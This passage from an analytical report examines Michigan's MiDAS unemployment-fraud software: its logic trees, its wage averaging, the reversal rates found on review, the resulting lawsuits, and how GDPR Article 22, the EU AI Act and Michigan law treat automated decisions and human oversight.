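3. A set of if-then rules, called logic trees, produced the finding. Claimants who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post had committed fraud. So had those who ticked certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they also denied giving false information on purpose.
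4. MiDAS demanded repayment, usually with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

Dividing a quarter's wages equally among its weeks could create earnings that never existed. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and drew benefits for the other nine weeks. MiDAS would record earnings of $400 in each of those nine weeks. One claimant's notice listed wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

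Unlike "good cause", intent is mostly a question of fact, since a claimant usually either knew that a report was false or didn't. But MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent, just as a benefit program might have no way to determine "good cause". MiDAS treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of intent.

Many claimants had a good reason for not answering the questionnaires. MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped drawing benefits and moved house. Claimants who had chosen email received a generic request to check their online account, which did not mention fraud.

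The software did not require any of this, since its specification let the agency choose, for each type of issue, between an automatic decision, a decision led by the system and a decision by staff alone. CSG, a consulting firm, had recommended that an examiner review the software's proposals, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020). But under CSG's design, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier.

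### Error rates with and without staff

After Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud findings, it reviewed every unappealed finding from the period. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures. The table's bottom row and last column are calculated from the published percentages.

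| | Decided by computer | Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share of findings reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Findings reversed | About 34,200 | About 9,900 | About 44,100 |

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) instead gives an error rate of 93% and about 40,000 people wrongly accused. The 93% comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 40,000 matches the agency's May 2017 estimate of how many people its review covered, including those whose findings it later upheld. The completed review covered 49,910 people, some with several cases.

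The federal court's opinion puts the total at 67,740 individuals, but this is probably a count of cases. The 62,784 cases in the review and the 4,955 that claimants had already resolved by appeal add up to 67,739.

It is harder to establish how many findings involved no human at all. The agency estimated for a lawsuit that only about 14.8% might have been fully automatic, but its own review classed 64% of the cases as decided by computer. The gap probably reflects different definitions, since a case where a staff member only clicked a button to record that no reply had arrived could count as automatic or not.

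A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, and they reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. In both situations the agency lacked evidence of fraud, which makes the finding wrong but doesn't show whether the claimant committed fraud. For most of the reversals, the agency concluded that claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so the software had often detected a real overpayment and wrongly classified it as fraud.

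Findings that went to an investigator held up more often, but this doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate, since the agency did not assign cases at random. More importantly, 44% of their findings were also reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding had used averaged wages. In another 15%, the reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. Staff had worked from the same faulty wage figures as the software, and the federal court found that staff could also use the same logic trees. An official could therefore handle a case without anyone considering the claimant's intent.

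### Four assumptions that fail

The sensor network described earlier could rank its options with a single utility function because one company received the benefits and paid the costs, but in Michigan the state collected money that claimants lost. The state demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. A program that scored outcomes by the money they brought in would always rank a finding of fraud above a finding of honest mistake here, because fraud brings in five times as much. Giving more weight to the claimant's loss would help, but an agency may not trade away the right to a fair hearing to lower its costs. The system has to exclude options that violate legal duties before it scores the rest, just as the risk limit excluded options in the health service example.

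Feedback on MiDAS's decisions also came far more slowly than engineers usually assume. In the sensor network, it was clear after 50 seconds whether a new node worked, but Michigan's agency finished its review almost four years after MiDAS issued its first findings. Appeals were misleading in the meantime, because only about 7% of cases were appealed. A program that learned from its own results would have counted the other 93% as successes, although the agency later reversed 70% of them.

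An engineer can usually undo a bad adjustment to a server, but a fraud finding is harder to undo, because a refund does not make up for months without the money or for the accusation itself. In December 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. That September it declared its findings void, and it later returned the money. The court ruled that people in his position could sue the state for damages. In the federal case, three of the five plaintiffs had filed for bankruptcy in 2016 with the agency's demands among their debts, although the court did not determine whether the demands caused the bankruptcies.

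The last assumption is that the operator shares the system's goal. CSG advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. In the operator model used for the sensor network, this reluctance would count as low willingness, so the system would call such an examiner less often. But an official's duty is to apply the law, even when that conflicts with the agency's targets. The agency later reversed many of its findings, so the reluctance looks more like sound judgement than a fault.

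The engineering models also have no role for the claimant. Unlike a server, a claimant can dispute their treatment and explain what the system failed to detect, and often has more information about the case than the official or the program.

### What still transfers

Explicit models of uncertainty would have revealed the problem with the wages. If an employer reports 5,200 for a quarter with no breakdown, the earnings in any one week could be anything from 0 to 5,200. A program that kept this range could not have determined that the claimant worked while on benefits, but it could still have requested the weekly figures from the employer.

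The same approach works for intent, provided the agency bases penalties on the belief and ignores the projected probability. For a claimant who never replied, subjective logic would give the opinion (0, 0, 1, a), where a is the base rate. The belief is 0, but if the agency assumed that 90% of such people were cheating, the projected probability of fraud would be 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, with no evidence about this claimant. An agency that relied on that figure could repeat MiDAS's mistake. The every-reading test is safer still. The outcome depends on whether the claimant acted intentionally, so the program would hand the case to a human operator.

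Run-time monitoring would have helped too, because some warning signs appeared quickly. The post office returned many letters as undeliverable, yet MiDAS kept sending letters to the same addresses. A monitor could have blocked any finding against someone whose letter had been returned.

A random check of decisions would also have taken little work. If a review would have overturned 85% of the automatic findings, a sample of 20 would have had a better than 99.9% chance of showing that most were wrong. The reviewers would have had to gather their own evidence, because applying the same logic trees to the same averaged wages would have confirmed almost every finding.

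Michigan had a planned fallback, but it was the wrong one, because the claimant lost when nobody replied. The agency should first have tried another way to reach the claimant, as with the parent's unanswered letter. It should also have collected nothing while a protest was open, which would have spared Bauserman the loss of his refund. The engineering idea of preparing for a failed action still applies, provided that the fallback protects the person with the most to lose.

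### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefit agency would normally need the third exception.

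For decisions based on a contract or consent, the article guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene, to state one's view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it leaves the details of the safeguards to the authorising law. The regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, lists human intervention and an explanation among the safeguards for all three kinds of decision.

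Under paragraph 4, an automated decision that relies on these exceptions may not use health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. A note about a child's fever is health data. So even if every permitted reading of "good cause" favoured the sick child's parent, the agency would need a specific legal basis before its program could act on the note.

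In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a probability score that one company calculated and another used. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

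According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it.

This ruling poses a difficulty for any system that sends an official a case with a confidence figure attached. If officials nearly always follow a displayed probability of 0.75, a claimant could argue that the program made the decision when it calculated the number. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to a program and an official in the same agency. The ruling's term "strongly" is also vague. The comparison suggested earlier, in which only half of the officials see the prediction, would provide evidence of how strongly they rely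 on it.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

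These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them from August 2026. They will apply to the listed high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Even then, Article 14 may not cover some of the systems that need it. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. MiDAS ran on hand-written logic trees, and the federal court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", so a European equivalent could well fall outside the Act. The 2026 regulation also appears to exclude software that scores applications for permits and licences from the high-risk category, although it states that bias in such tools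 can restrict people's rights. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it covers automated decisions regardless of the technology used.

### Whether a flag or a confidence figure is enough

After MiDAS, the Michigan Legislature amended the *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936) to bar the agency from finding intentional misrepresentation solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. The provision does not stop software from concluding that there was no fraud, so the restriction applies only where an error would hurt the claimant.

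Public authorities must usually give reasons as well. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a duty to state the legal basis and how the facts led to the decision, so that the person affected can understand and contest it. The table applies all four duties to the mechanisms in a benefit program.

| Duty | Does a flag meet it? | Does a confidence figure meet it? | What else the agency needs |
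|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if it brings in an official who really decides | No; a refusal at 99% confidence is still automated | A legal basis and safeguards for the cases that stay automated |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Partly, by marking where the output is open to doubt | Partly, if officials know what the number measures | Officials with the time and power to overrule the program |
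| Michigan's rule on fraud | Only if the employee then examines the facts | No | A separate finding of intent |
| Duty to give reasons | No, though it identifies the point that needs a reason | No; 0.75 is not a reason | A written reason that refers to the facts |

A decision that passes the every-reading test may still be unlawful to automate. The program can refuse the parent with an income of 1,400 without settling "good cause", but the refusal is a fully automated decision with legal effects, so Article 22 applies to it.

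### Whether to put judgement into code at all

Some lawyers think software should not be used to apply provisions that call for judgement. Guintchev and colleagues exclude discretionary powers from their study because they consider only reasonable uses of automation. The Australian commentators cited at the start of the report, and most of the Spanish scholars whom Arias and colleagues describe, take a similar view. The argument is partly about legality, since a public body may act only within the powers the law gives it, and a power to judge each case does not allow it to set one answer for all of them. It is also about fairness to the individual. The MiDAS questionnaire offered eight possible explanations, the last of which was "Other", but an official is supposed to consider everything relevant to a case, including facts that nobody foresaw when the programmers designed the form.

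The opposing argument is that agencies already automate decisions, and programmers already interpret the law when they do. Guintchev and colleagues point out that when a law leaves something open, the programmer has to interpret it, and different programmers may do so differently. On this view, it is better to mark the interpretation in code that lawyers can read and challenge than to leave it hidden. Automating only the clear provisions doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody can reliably identify them in advance. Guintchev and colleagues give the example of an EU regulation on truck drivers' hours, which a device in the vehicle applies. The regulation explicitly defines terms such as "driving time", yet the way devices calculate drivers' hours has led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany.

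Formal code has drawbacks too, because most people can't read it and it may produce a result without an explicit reason. Guintchev and colleagues therefore recommend neither natural nor formal language for laws about people's rights.

The Michigan case supports both sides. The system applied one bad rule about silence to thousands of people, which would have been much less likely if each examiner had decided separately. But once the logic trees were disclosed in court, anyone could see that three particular answers led to a finding of fraud. An examiner's private habit of disbelieving certain excuses would have been much harder to prove. The written rule also made correction easier, since reviewers could overturn every finding based on silence without arguing about each one. Claimants gained these advantages only after years of litigation, so the case for reviewable code depends on the agency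 publishing it before use.

The critics are right to object to code that answers an open question, especially when the result is a penalty. Their argument is weaker against code that records only that the question is open and who must answer it. In Michigan, a program that stopped at the word "intentional" would have left the judgement to staff and still found the overpayments. The questions and facts on the screen would still have influenced what staff noticed, which is a reason to let officials add facts and to publish the form along with the code.

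### Who may settle the meaning

Agencies can exceed their authority when they set rules for software, although discussions of law and code often concentrate on programmers who make legal choices without authority. In Michigan, the software company FAST wrote the code, but the agency had exclusive control of the logic trees, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency had approved the rule that silence proves intent. The rule was wrong because an agency can't remove a requirement from a statute it administers. A flag that names the agency as the authority on a term should therefore also state the limits of that authority.

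A legislature has more freedom, and Michigan's used it in two ways in the same section of the Act: it required an employee to judge intent in fraud cases, and it defined a vague standard for waiving repayment in other cases. The agency must waive repayment if repayment would be "contrary to equity and good conscience", which the Act defines as any of three situations. One is a low household income over the previous six months, measured against 150% of the federal poverty guidelines, which software can calculate. Another is a clerical error by the agency. The third is wrong wage information that the claimant gave "without the intent to misrepresent", so applying the definition can still require judging intent.

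The legislature has left the term "good cause" open, so several parties can each settle part of its meaning. Officials and tribunals decide single cases, while a higher court can rule out a reading for everyone. The agency's lawyers can publish guidance and approve the list of readings that the program tries, as long as they neither add nor drop a condition. The software company can decide how to represent the readings but not which ones to include. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a similar distinction for AI agents, arguing that an organisation's rules for its own agent can limit what the agent has access to but do not settle the legal authority under which it acts.

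Michigan now uses the simplest form of hand-over, in which officials make every judgement of intent. Since August 2015, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The process uses no threshold or confidence score. It takes more staff time than a selective hand-over, but no case can skip human review because a program's confidence score was too high. The agency's announcement gives no error rate for the new process, so it doesn't show whether staff decide better than they did when they relied on the logic trees.

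Future disputes will also depend on records of who decided. In the federal case, an employee swore that she had decided the claims of Hyon Pak, another plaintiff. But the log showed that an employee had opened his cases and that MiDAS had closed them automatically about four hours later. The court refused to let the claimants sue as a group partly because the amount of human involvement varied so much between them. Because a name beside a case isn't enough to show that a person decided it, an agency that mixes automated and human decisions should log which evidence the official opened and the reason they wrote, with the time of each, before the program sends a notice.
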